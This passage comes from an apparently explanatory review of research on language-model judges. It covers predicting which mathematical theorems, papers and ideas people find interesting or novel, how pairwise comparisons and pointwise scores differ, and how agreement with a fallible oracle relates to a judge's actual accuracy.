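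The measure is AUROC, here the chance that a theorem someone singled out ranks above one from the same subfield that nobody did.

| Scorer | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| All features | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Language model, statement only | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Features and language model | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

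No single feature did as well as all of them together. Adding how often later proofs used a theorem didn't help, so the features that predict these choices are already available when the proof is finished. Giving the language model the proof as well improved its results by 0.03 to 0.05. It then did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists. Gangloff's explanation is that the model has information about the canon, the results people teach and survey, which a proof doesn't contain. Combining the two scorers helped because each had information that the other lacked.

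These figures would be lower if the task were to choose between two good theorems, because every pair contains a theorem that somebody singled out and one that nobody did, usually a routine lemma. Main results are also rare, at about one theorem in 74. If the scores of main results and other theorems follow normal curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.78 means that only about one in eight of the 3,205 highest-scoring theorems would be a listed main result, which is about nine times the rate from picking at random.

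Gangloff tested a harder choice by having a language model write duller versions, such as special cases and weaker statements, of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features ranked the real theorem above all its variants in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for a random pick. This small advantage did not carry over to types of variant missing from the training data.

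### Is interestingness merely personal?

Gangloff also measured how much three ways of singling out theorems have in common: main results, curated lists and named theorems. A single set of weights fitted to all three ranked main results with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.783 for weights adjusted to main results. Chance is 0.5, so the shared weights kept 91% of the signal above chance (0.258 of 0.283). They kept 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems.

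Interestingness is at least partly shared between communities, because weights learned from one group's choices can predict another's. Mathlib's shared weights were almost as good as weights fitted to Metamath, a library built by a different community, at picking out the Metamath theorems on the famous list of 100 (0.769 and 0.778). In a third library, HOL Light, Mathlib's weights predicted which theorems carry a person's name better than HOL Light's own weights did. There were also no detectable differences in taste between subfields such as algebra and probability, and giving each subfield separate weights made the predictions slightly worse.

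The 91% to 99% shouldn't be taken at face value, partly because the shared weights were tested on the same three sets of choices they were fitted to, so some overlap is built in. When Gangloff trained weights on one set of choices and tested them on another, AUROC fell by 0.018 to 0.077, and the largest drop was roughly a quarter of the signal above chance. The weights also failed on Metamath theorems whose names don't refer to a person, such as the commutative law, ranking these elementary laws below ordinary results with an AUROC of 0.416.

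The choices also come mostly from groups, which average out their members' tastes. To study individuals, Gangloff looked at which of their own results 20,144 papers stated in their introductions. Individual authors had stable preferences, but these were small compared with the preferences they shared. However, the features worked much less well on ordinary papers, where much of a proof's structure is implicit. Features of the statement reached only 0.529, features of the proof 0.626, and the language model 0.669. Tastes that the features can't express would not show up as differences between authors.

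Finally, mathematicians single out theorems for reasons other than interest. A textbook result may be on a list because it is easy to teach, and a famous author's theorem is more likely to get a name. The language model's prompt made a similar substitution by explaining "interesting" as how significant or central mathematicians would consider the result. Gangloff accepts much of this and calls the quantity interestingness "as practised". Agreement among people with the same training shows that they share a standard, which may not be objective.

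The study therefore refutes the extreme view that interestingness is only individual whim. It is consistent with a weaker view, that mathematicians agree a landmark theorem is more interesting than a bookkeeping lemma but often disagree about two serious theorems. The study provides little evidence about that disagreement, because no two mathematicians independently judged the same pair. The ratings collected by Mishra and colleagues fit the weaker view, since models could predict the average rating even though individuals differed widely.

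### What do citations measure?

The third meaning is later attention, and citations are its most common measure in science. Tong and colleagues trained models, which they called Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited of two papers. They counted a prediction as correct only if the model picked the right paper with the two shown in either order, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the results for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

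| Reference | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (Altmetric) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The training data ended in 2024, so the second row shows that the model did more than learn which old papers became famous. On the first set of pairs, GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without any such training. With 1,000 pairs, each score has a margin of error of more than two points, so the two models are about equally good. Training on hundreds of thousands of pairs brought a fairly small model up to the level of a much stronger one.

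Training on citations also improved agreement with peer reviewers by almost 12 points. Reviewers score a paper before it has had much time to collect citations, so citations and review scores must partly depend on the same properties. We can't conclude that the model judges quality better than popularity, because the pairs in the third row may have been easier.

Fame could also explain the gain from training, so Tong and colleagues tested pairs linked to the same computer scientist and matched by quarter and subfield, as well as pairs of papers on closely similar topics. Training still improved their two Qwen3 models by 8 to 12 points. The gain therefore can't come only from recognising prominent authors or popular subjects, though the researchers acknowledge that no such control removes every bias.

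But the model is prompted to pick the paper with the higher citation count, which is a narrower task than judging whether a paper is interesting. In one published example, it compares an algorithm for training language models with a method for generating training instructions, and picks the algorithm. Its reasons include the relevance of the topic, "citation momentum" and the longer useful life of optimisation methods. These reasons make sense for forecasting attention, but they would be odd reasons to find a paper interesting.

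Scientists also cite papers for many reasons besides interest. They may cite a dataset because they used it, a technical lemma because their proof needs it, or a paper because they think it is wrong. In Gangloff's data, the language model was much worse at predicting which results of a paper later authors would cite (0.591) than at predicting which theorems curators would list (0.81).

Another difficulty is that Tong and colleagues define potential impact to include all future citations, but a label can only count those a paper has received so far. Papers from 2025 have had little time to be cited. An idea that takes ten years to catch on is therefore labelled the loser of its pair, and a model trained on such labels learns to score similar ideas lower. The researchers list this among their study's limitations.

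The contribution of the citation labels is also less clear when the judge is used to train another model. When Scientific Judge provided the reward, a panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. When the reward came from the version of the judge without citation training, the figure was 73.0%. Nobody carried out the ideas, so it isn't known whether either trained model's ideas would have led to papers with more citations.

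*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses another kind of community record, journal decisions, on the theory that unwritten standards get lost when somebody turns them into instructions. These decisions also reflect a community's choices rather than measure interest, and they have their own biases.

### Experts and models on opposite sides

A literature search can settle part of a dispute about novelty, but most studies assess how far an idea goes beyond earlier work, which no search can show.

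*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tests novelty judgements on research questions. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that language models reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. Other models received the earlier work that had inspired each paper and wrote five questions of their own. In 50 cases, two experts and two language models judged whether the paper's question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious. The experts did not know where the questions came from.

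| Evaluator | Preferred the paper's question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 39 | 7 | 4 |
| Second expert | 28 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 41 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 26 | 15 |

The two experts agreed with each other on 60% of the cases, and the two models agreed with each other on 52%. Agreement between an expert and a model ranged from 22%, for the first expert and Gemini, to 40%.

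The totals in the table explain most of these figures. The first expert preferred the paper's question 39 times and Gemini only 4 times, so they could not have agreed on more than 30% of cases. Had they picked at random with the same totals, they would have agreed on about 19%. The experts agreed with each other on 60% of cases, but with their totals they would have agreed on 49% by chance. Cohen's kappa is about 0.2 for the experts and below 0.1 for every other combination. The study gives strong evidence that experts and models tend to prefer questions from different sources, but little evidence that anyone, including the experts, could reliably tell which particular questions from the paper were less obvious than the ones they were paired with.

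Part of the models' preference may come from the study's design. In the main comparison, GPT-5.5 wins if any of its five questions scores higher than the paper's single question. A judge that assigned scores at random, without ties, would pick GPT-5.5 five times out of six. The same advantage applies in the 50 cases if the models' own scores also decided which of the five questions was best.

The experts' explanation for their preference was better supported. They found many of the generated questions narrow, like small changes to the background papers. When the researchers asked Gemini to rate how closely each question was tied to a single source, on a scale from 0 to 3, the papers' questions averaged 0.47. The generated questions averaged between 1.00 and 1.55, even though only the broadest of each five counted. Gemini could therefore detect narrowness when asked about it, but narrowness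 apparently had little effect on its novelty judgements.

### The same ideas with a different prompt

If a model applies its own notion of novelty, the wording of the question may change that notion. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested this with pairs of papers in which one should clearly be more novel. They chose the papers from submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, by searching the reviews for explicit remarks about originality. A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its ratings were in the top tenth for its area. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions.

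A second set paired ideas from the best conference papers with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that had been told only the research area. The researchers assumed that the model's ideas were less novel. To check this, a computer science professor judged 30 pairs without knowing the sources, including 25 that the strongest model judge had got wrong, and chose the human idea every time.

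Six language models judged the pairs under several prompts. One prompt told them that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On the pairs with generated ideas, switching from the first prompt to the second lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points and changed 55.8% of its verdicts. Ties counted as errors, so some of the lost accuracy may come from pairs that the model began calling ties. But the share of changed verdicts is calculated without the labels, so mistakes in the labels can't explain it.

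One possible reason is that mentioning reviewers shows the model whose standard to apply. It then predicts a community's verdict, which models seem to do fairly well, instead of using its own idea of what "novel" means. But this can't be a general rule, because in TASTE, Claude Opus 5 agreed with researchers more often when it gave its own judgement than when it predicted theirs.

No prompt was best for every model, and the most stable model differed between the two sets. On human-written pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped about 21 points when the reviewers were left out, while GPT-5.4 dropped only about 7. On generated ideas, GPT-5.4 was the more sensitive of the two. A team that checks scorers on published papers, as many do, could therefore choose the one that is less stable on generated ideas.

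The format of the ideas did not explain the problem. The prompts still shifted the results in the same directions after every idea was rewritten as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism, which should remove most differences in style between people and models. Some prompt changes altered more than two thirds of the verdicts on these rewritten ideas.

Neither more reasoning effort nor more information helped much. Reducing the models' reasoning effort usually made no significant difference. Giving them abstracts of related papers improved accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some models. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a correct verdict on a single idea into a wrong one, and found that a model could overlook what was new. For example, one idea combined two known concepts, and the reviewers had considered the combination original. After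 seeing a separate paper on each concept, the model dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients.

The instability also affects comparisons between idea-generating systems, a common use of such scorers. When the researchers compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family, changing only the prompt altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. It shifted the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points, enough to reduce a 60% share to 31%.

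## Does asking for a comparison instead of a score change agreement?

Pairwise judgement, where the scorer compares two items, usually, though not always, agrees better with the reference judgements than pointwise scoring, where it rates each item alone. The two formats often give different answers. They would give the same answer if the scorer assigned each item a fixed value and its scale were fine enough to express that value. Even rewording the question can reverse a model's verdict on novelty, and switching formats is a bigger change.

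### What each format gains and loses

A judge giving scores must keep the same idea of what a 7 means from one item to the next, or its scores can reverse its preference. Scores also produce many ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 66.5% of the time. A comparison needs no scale, and it lets the judge weigh qualities that aren't in a scoring guide, such as how persuasive a legal argument is.

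A judge that sees two items side by side can react to any difference between them, including differences that shouldn't count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) told four open models to judge only whether a response followed formatting instructions. Both responses in each pair followed all the instructions, so the correct answer was a tie, but one sounded more assertive, was wordier or flattered the user. The models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. When they scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs.

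In another test, on MT-Bench, the researchers rewrote the response a model had judged worse, adding one of the same three features. The model's preference switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of comparisons, but in only about 9% of cases when it scored the responses separately. This doesn't prove that separate scores are better, because a scorer that gives most answers the same mark will rarely switch but will also miss real differences. Some of the rewritten responses may also have been better than the originals.

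*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found the same sensitivity in models that judge speech. One model's scores did not change when a recording became louder, yet in direct comparisons it chose the louder version 59% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave competing answers nearly the same scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, but when they had to pick a winner, their choice often changed from one attempt to the next. Comparisons are also open to position bias.

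Comparing every pair in a large set takes many more model calls than scoring each item. Scoring n items takes n calls, while comparing every pair in both orders, as *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) does, takes n × (n − 1) calls per judge. For 100 items, that is 9,900 calls instead of 100.

Sorting needs far fewer comparisons than comparing every pair, about n × log₂ n, or about 660 for 100 items. But it assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Language models sometimes violate this assumption, so *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces a sorting method that keeps several possible orders wherever the model is unsure. For very large sets, the method ranks a sample and then places each remaining item by binary search, which takes about seven comparisons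 per item with a sample of 100.

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the top item is any good. A funder who compares ten hopeless proposals still gets a winner.

### Lawyers with and without a checklist

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both scores and comparisons on 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote texts at three intended levels of quality, following instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. The paper treated the intended order of these levels as the correct ranking.

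Fifty-one practising lawyers alternated between scoring three texts on one task and comparing three texts in pairs on the next. For scoring, they used an expert-written rubric, a checklist that awards and deducts points. They gave 1,539 scores and 1,530 preferences. Language models then judged the same material. The table shows how often each judge favoured the text from the higher level, counting ties as half.

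| Judge | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

The lawyers and all eight models tested agreed with the reference judgements more when they made comparisons than when they gave rubric scores. For the lawyers, the gain was 12.7 points (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6). They were also faster at comparing, with a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison and 4.7 minutes per rubric score. The Claude models may have done well partly because another Claude model had decided what "excellent" would look like.

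Models also agreed more with the lawyers when both made comparisons. The average rank correlation between GPT-5.4's order of the three levels and the lawyers' order was 0.375 with comparisons and 0.200 with rubrics. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.611 with comparisons and 0.242 with rubrics. These correlations are noisy because each task has only three levels.

However, the experiment changed two things at once, because lawyers with a rubric saw one text at a time and also had to follow a checklist. The checklists had problems of their own. When a criterion could have separated two levels, both texts got the same points about three quarters of the time. GPT-5.4 fell below 50% because it deducted more points from better texts, averaging 3.0 from excellent ones and 1.9 from intermediate ones. Without deductions, its average score put excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. A fairer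 test would have set comparison against a single overall mark for each text, but the experiment did not include one.

Length is a more serious problem. The better text was the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, so a rule that always picked the longer text would have beaten every judge in the table. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after Claude had rewritten the weaker text to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers chose the excellent text 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

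Suppose length adds L points to the excellent text's share when that text is longer and subtracts L when it is shorter, while everything else adds Q points in both cases. Then 50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7, so L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. When the excellent text was longer, about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for it was thus linked to length. With length balanced, they would have chosen the excellent text about 57% of the time, not much more than the 54.2% with rubrics. The two figures cover different pairs, and length may have affected rubric scores too. Longer texts may also contain more useful analysis, so not all of the effect of length is bias. But the study doesn't show that comparison helps much once length is balanced.

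### The same experts judge the same paintings

The lawyers seldom saw identical texts, so their judgements can't show whether people agree more with each other when scoring or when comparing. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible to check, because its experts judged the same Chinese paintings both ways. Five experts judged 50 flower-and-bird paintings, another five judged 50 landscapes, and a third group judged 50 figure paintings. Each expert first rated every painting in their set from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, the same experts compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same five dimensions.

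The researchers turned the ratings into preferences on those 612 pairs, so that both formats had the same three labels: one painting, the other or a tie. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 28.7% when the preferences came from ratings. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. Kendall's W, which measures from 0 to 1 how similar the experts' full rankings are, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

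Some of the advantage of comparisons may come from practice, because every expert had already rated the paintings before comparing them. A lack of guidance about the scale probably doesn't explain it, since the experts could consult reference paintings for each score level while rating. Even so, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s from 10% to 81%.

Comparison took about 108 hours of expert time and rating took about 7, or 7.2 hours and 28 minutes per expert. With that difference in cost, a larger panel of raters may be a better use of the money. Rankings from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the whole panel's comparisons, while rankings from three experts' ratings correlated at 0.910 with the whole panel's ratings. Three raters need less than an hour and a half between them. (This favours the raters somewhat, because three experts make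 up most of a panel of five.)

Zhao and colleagues also used the ratings to convert the ranking into scores from 1 to 5, which comparisons alone couldn't do. The fixed points for this conversion were paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on.

If experts agree with each other more when they compare than when they score, their comparisons are a less noisy reference, which raises the maximum agreement a scorer can reach with them. A scorer can then agree more with experts who switch to comparing, even if its own judgements are no better. This could explain part of the rise in agreement between GPT-5.4 and the lawyers, since both had switched from scores to comparisons.

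### Changing only the scorer's format

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested scoring and comparison against the same reference judgements. It used 654 pairs of web pages, each pair built by models from the same request. Experts used detailed checklists to label the better page or a tie. Seventeen language models then judged the pages. In both formats, a model gave marks from 1 to 5 on the same criteria, and the page with the higher total won. The only difference was whether the model saw the two pages separately or together.

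Showing the models both pages raised their agreement with the experts by more than eight percentage points on average. GPT-4.1, the best model, went from 60.9% to 70.3%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 59.2% to 70.2%. Human experts who compared the pages reached 84.6%. These models date from 2025, so the gap between models and people may have narrowed since. The gain from comparison is the more useful result because it can't be due to a change of criteria.

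*MENLO* (2025) also kept the criteria constant while models judged how native-like responses in 47 languages sounded. Showing the models both responses improved their accuracy at predicting preferences by up to 18 points. Giving them a few marked examples instead helped only a little, leaving them about 15 points less accurate on average than when they saw both responses. The second response was apparently a better reference point than the examples.

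### Good agreement overall, poor choices for each prompt

Many systems generate several answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n selection. Landesberg tested how well a scorer picks the best answer on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored them all, and a stored quality score for each answer served as the oracle.

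Over all 20,000 answers, GPT-5's scores correlated with the oracle's at 0.47, which many teams would accept as moderate agreement. A best-of-n system chooses only between answers to the same prompt, so Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its four scores, did the same for the oracle's scores, and correlated what was left. This within-prompt correlation was only 0.27.

Differences between prompts raise the pooled figure, as in the earlier example of an easy and a hard prompt. They account for 81% of the variance in the oracle's scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's. These figures imply that agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing an answer.

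Landesberg measures the usefulness of a scorer by its recovery, the share of the possible gain from selection that it achieves:

recovery = (quality of chosen answer − average quality) ÷ (quality of best answer − average quality)

Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, with an average of about 0.74. A scorer that picks the best answer has a recovery of 100%. One that gives all four the same score picks at random, so its recovery is 0% on average. If a scorer's only mistake is to swap the top two, it orders five of the six pairs correctly, an agreement of 83%. But it picks the answer worth 0.70, which is below average, so its recovery is −27%. A scorer with high pairwise agreement can therefore still select badly if its errors are at the top of the ranking.

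GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. GPT-5 and the oracle agreed on 67.6% of pairs where neither had a tie, but agreement was 55.2% with ties counted as half. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised the pooled correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart.

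Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers directly and compared the results with GPT-5's separate scores for the same answers.

| Measure | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement without ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs that had been ties. GPT-5 had given equal scores to both answers in 3,662 pairs where the oracle preferred one. In direct comparison, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and agreed with the oracle 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently tell apart many of the answers it had scored equally.

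The rise from 21.1% to 61.2% applies to choosing between two answers and may not carry over to larger sets. The task was also easier because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. When Landesberg compared all six pairs among four answers, recovery was lower than with separate scores, falling from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Comparison also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and the 40 prompts may be unusual, since GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was far above the 21.0% in the main test.

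Asking for comparisons also did not improve the ranking of conference papers. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 submissions to a machine learning conference from their titles and abstracts. Its direct ratings had a rank correlation of 0.422 with the reviewers' scores, while Elo ratings from about ten comparisons per paper had a correlation of 0.410. Both correspond to ordering roughly 64% of pairs the way the reviewers did.

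Like GPT-5's scores, the ratings were weakened by ties, with 87 papers sharing the top mark. Comparison can break ties correctly only if the judge can tell the papers apart, which a small, older model may not be able to do from an abstract.

Comparison did change where the scores fell. With a pass mark of 6, direct rating rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4%. This was partly because the researchers had stretched the Elo ratings to fill the 1-to-10 scale. In a larger test on 11,513 submissions, they set a separate pass mark for each method so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers' scores did. Direct rating then agreed slightly better with the reviewers' decisions (a kappa of 0.112, against 0.079 for Elo) and needed about a quarter as many calls.

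### Is the advantage larger for subjective criteria?

Comparison should improve agreement on subjective criteria, because they give the judge no fixed standard and a second item partly makes up for that. The painting experts' results fit this expectation. Their agreement improved most on overall quality and artistic conception, and least on brush technique and coloration. But all five dimensions are matters of taste to some degree, and none is testable.

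Liu and colleagues have the most direct evidence on language models. When GPT-4-turbo compared texts instead of scoring them, its rank correlation with people's judgements rose from 0.44 to 0.53 on the coherence of summaries, from 0.28 to 0.36 on how surprising stories were, and from 0.38 to 0.49 on their complexity. On consistency, whether a summary is faithful to its source, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.47. That may be because consistency is the easiest of these criteria to check, but people had also given 86.7% of the summaries the top mark for it, which left few differences to detect. On one set of news summaries, comparison didn't help with fluency, although fluency is fairly subjective.

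Comparison can matter less when the question is easier to check. When Li and colleagues replaced marks from 1 to 5 with a list of pass-or-fail tests, DeepSeek-V3 reached 66.3% agreement judging one page at a time, close to the 67.1% it had reached by comparing pages. GPT-4.1 improved to 65.0% but stayed about five points below its result with comparison. In the formatting test by Tripathi and colleagues, which used a strictly testable criterion, separate scores were usually right and comparisons were usually wrong. However, every pair in that result was a true tie, which favours a scorer that rarely detects a difference.

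None of these studies had the same scorers judge the same items in both formats on both a strictly testable criterion and a subjective one. Landesberg had suitable data for the testable criterion, with 512 maths problems and 32 answers to each, all marked right or wrong. Scoring the answers separately gave a pooled correlation of 0.38, a within-problem correlation of 0.30 and a recovery of 30%, but no model compared the answers directly.

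## Does agreement with the oracle mean that the scorer is accurate?

Asking a scorer for comparisons often raises its agreement with the oracle, but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the scorer picks the item that is actually better. It is guaranteed to equal agreement only if the oracle is always right.

Suppose for now that one item in each pair really is better and that neither side declares ties. The scorer and the oracle then match if both are right or both are wrong. If the scorer's accuracy is a, the oracle's is c, and their errors are independent, then

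agreement = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

For a = 0.8 and c = 0.9, this is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. The scorer looks worse than it is because most of the oracle's mistakes count against it. Anyone who knows the oracle's accuracy can reverse the calculation:

a = (agreement + c − 1) ÷ (2c − 1)

This gives 0.64 ÷ 0.8, which recovers the 80%. But the result depends on knowing c. If the oracle's true accuracy were 85%, the same 74% agreement would imply a scorer accuracy of 84%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a version of the formula for human labellers who make one kind of error more often than the other, and warns that uncertainty about their error rates makes the estimate for the judge uncertain too.

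"Independent" means that the scorer is no more likely to be wrong on pairs the oracle gets wrong than on other pairs. A more general formula, which Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive for any two yes-or-no classifiers, doesn't need this assumption:

agreement = 1 − scorer's error rate − oracle's error rate + 2 × share of pairs both get wrong

The table applies it to the same scorer and oracle, with accuracies of 80% and 90%. The last column shows the scorer accuracy that someone would calculate by wrongly assuming independence.

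| Oracle errors that the scorer repeats | Agreement | Accuracy calculated from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% |
| One in five (independent errors) | 74% | 80% |
| Half | 80% | 87.5% |
| All | 90% | 100% |

Agreement understates accuracy if the scorer repeats fewer than half of the oracle's errors, and overstates it if the scorer repeats more than half. In the last row, the scorer is wrong on a fifth of the pairs, but because of shared mistakes it still agrees with the oracle 90% of the time. A perfect scorer would have the same agreement with this oracle, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish the two scorers.

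The scorer and the oracle can err on the same pairs even if they share no misconceptions, because some pairs are hard for both. Suppose both are always right on the easy half of the pairs, while on the hard half the scorer is right 60% of the time and the oracle 80%. Their overall accuracies are still 80% and 90%. Even if their errors are independent within the hard half, they agree on 78% of all pairs, instead of the 74% expected if their errors were independent across all pairs. The formula then estimates the scorer's accuracy at 85%.

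Adding a third judge makes it possible to estimate accuracy without knowing how good the oracle is. Platanios and colleagues show that if three judges make independent errors and all do better than chance, their three agreement rates determine their accuracies. Suppose a third judge with an accuracy of 70% is added to the example. It agrees with the scorer on 62% of pairs and with the oracle on 66%. If all three accuracies are above 50%, only 80%, 90% and 70% produce agreement rates of 74%, 62% and 66%. The method fails if the judges tend to make mistakes on the same pairs.

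### How often do judges share mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set with a known better response in each pair. The three models were right on 91% to 93% of pairs. Two of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.56.

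By the general formula, two such judges agree on about 94% of pairs, compared with 85% if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from a dataset about safety, the models' average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Two judges would then agree on about 84% of pairs, although each is wrong on nearly three in ten. Using one of these models as the oracle for another would therefore make the second look much more accurate than it is.

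Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right appears to make the same error. This matters more when the judges make few real errors. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause of the overlap, but on RewardBench it barely changed when they adjusted for how hard the pairs were for smaller models.

Choosing an oracle from another company didn't make its errors more independent of the scorer's. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between models from Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. A weaker model's errors may therefore be more independent of the scorer's than those of a model of similar strength, though the weaker model also makes more errors.

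Even very high agreement between people doesn't show that an oracle is right, because they can be wrong together. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two annotators scored whether pairs of records referred to the same thing, and their kappa was 0.90. The true answers were known, and the annotators' average score was on the correct side for only 91.3% of pairs. They recognised every true match but accepted 17.3% of the non-matching pairs, so all their errors were false positives.

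The right correction for a fallible oracle depends on which of the oracle's errors the scorer repeats. For example, in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a small grading model on a larger model's verdicts about whether answers were correct, then tested it against the larger model's verdicts on other answers. On one set of science questions, the small model matched the large one 99.7% of the time. The large model had matched people on 97.5% of 3,212 answers from all the tasks.

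If people were always right and the two models' errors were independent, the small model could match the large one at most 97.5% of the time. The formula for independent errors would give the small model an impossible accuracy of 102%. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instead assume that the small model is as likely to follow the large one when the large one is wrong as when it is right. This lowers the estimated agreement with people from 99.7% to 97.2%. Their assumption is reasonable for a model trained to imitate its oracle, but people were not always right either. They caused 19% of the disagreements by misreading, and the large model caused 17% the same way.

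### Can a judge grade a question it can't answer?

In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), the oracle is a group of financial professionals, and agreement with them depends heavily on the judge's knowledge. The professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and corrected their reference answers. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or not sure. The study dropped the 14% of responses without a clear verdict.

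Five of the models then judged 604 pairs, each containing one correct and one incorrect response to the same question. They saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. They judged without a reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with one written by a person. The annotators had also marked each judge's own responses, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the experts.

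| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: own answer | Answered wrongly: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
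| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Ignoring ties, GPT-4o's kappa of 0.78 on questions it can answer corresponds to agreement on about 89% of pairs, and its kappa of 0.30 on questions it cannot answer corresponds to about 65%. Overall agreement therefore depends on how many of the questions the judge can answer. If GPT-4o could answer 90% of the questions in a validation set, it would agree with the experts on about 87% of pairs. If it could answer only 30% of the questions in later use, the same judge applying the same criterion would agree with them on only about 72%.

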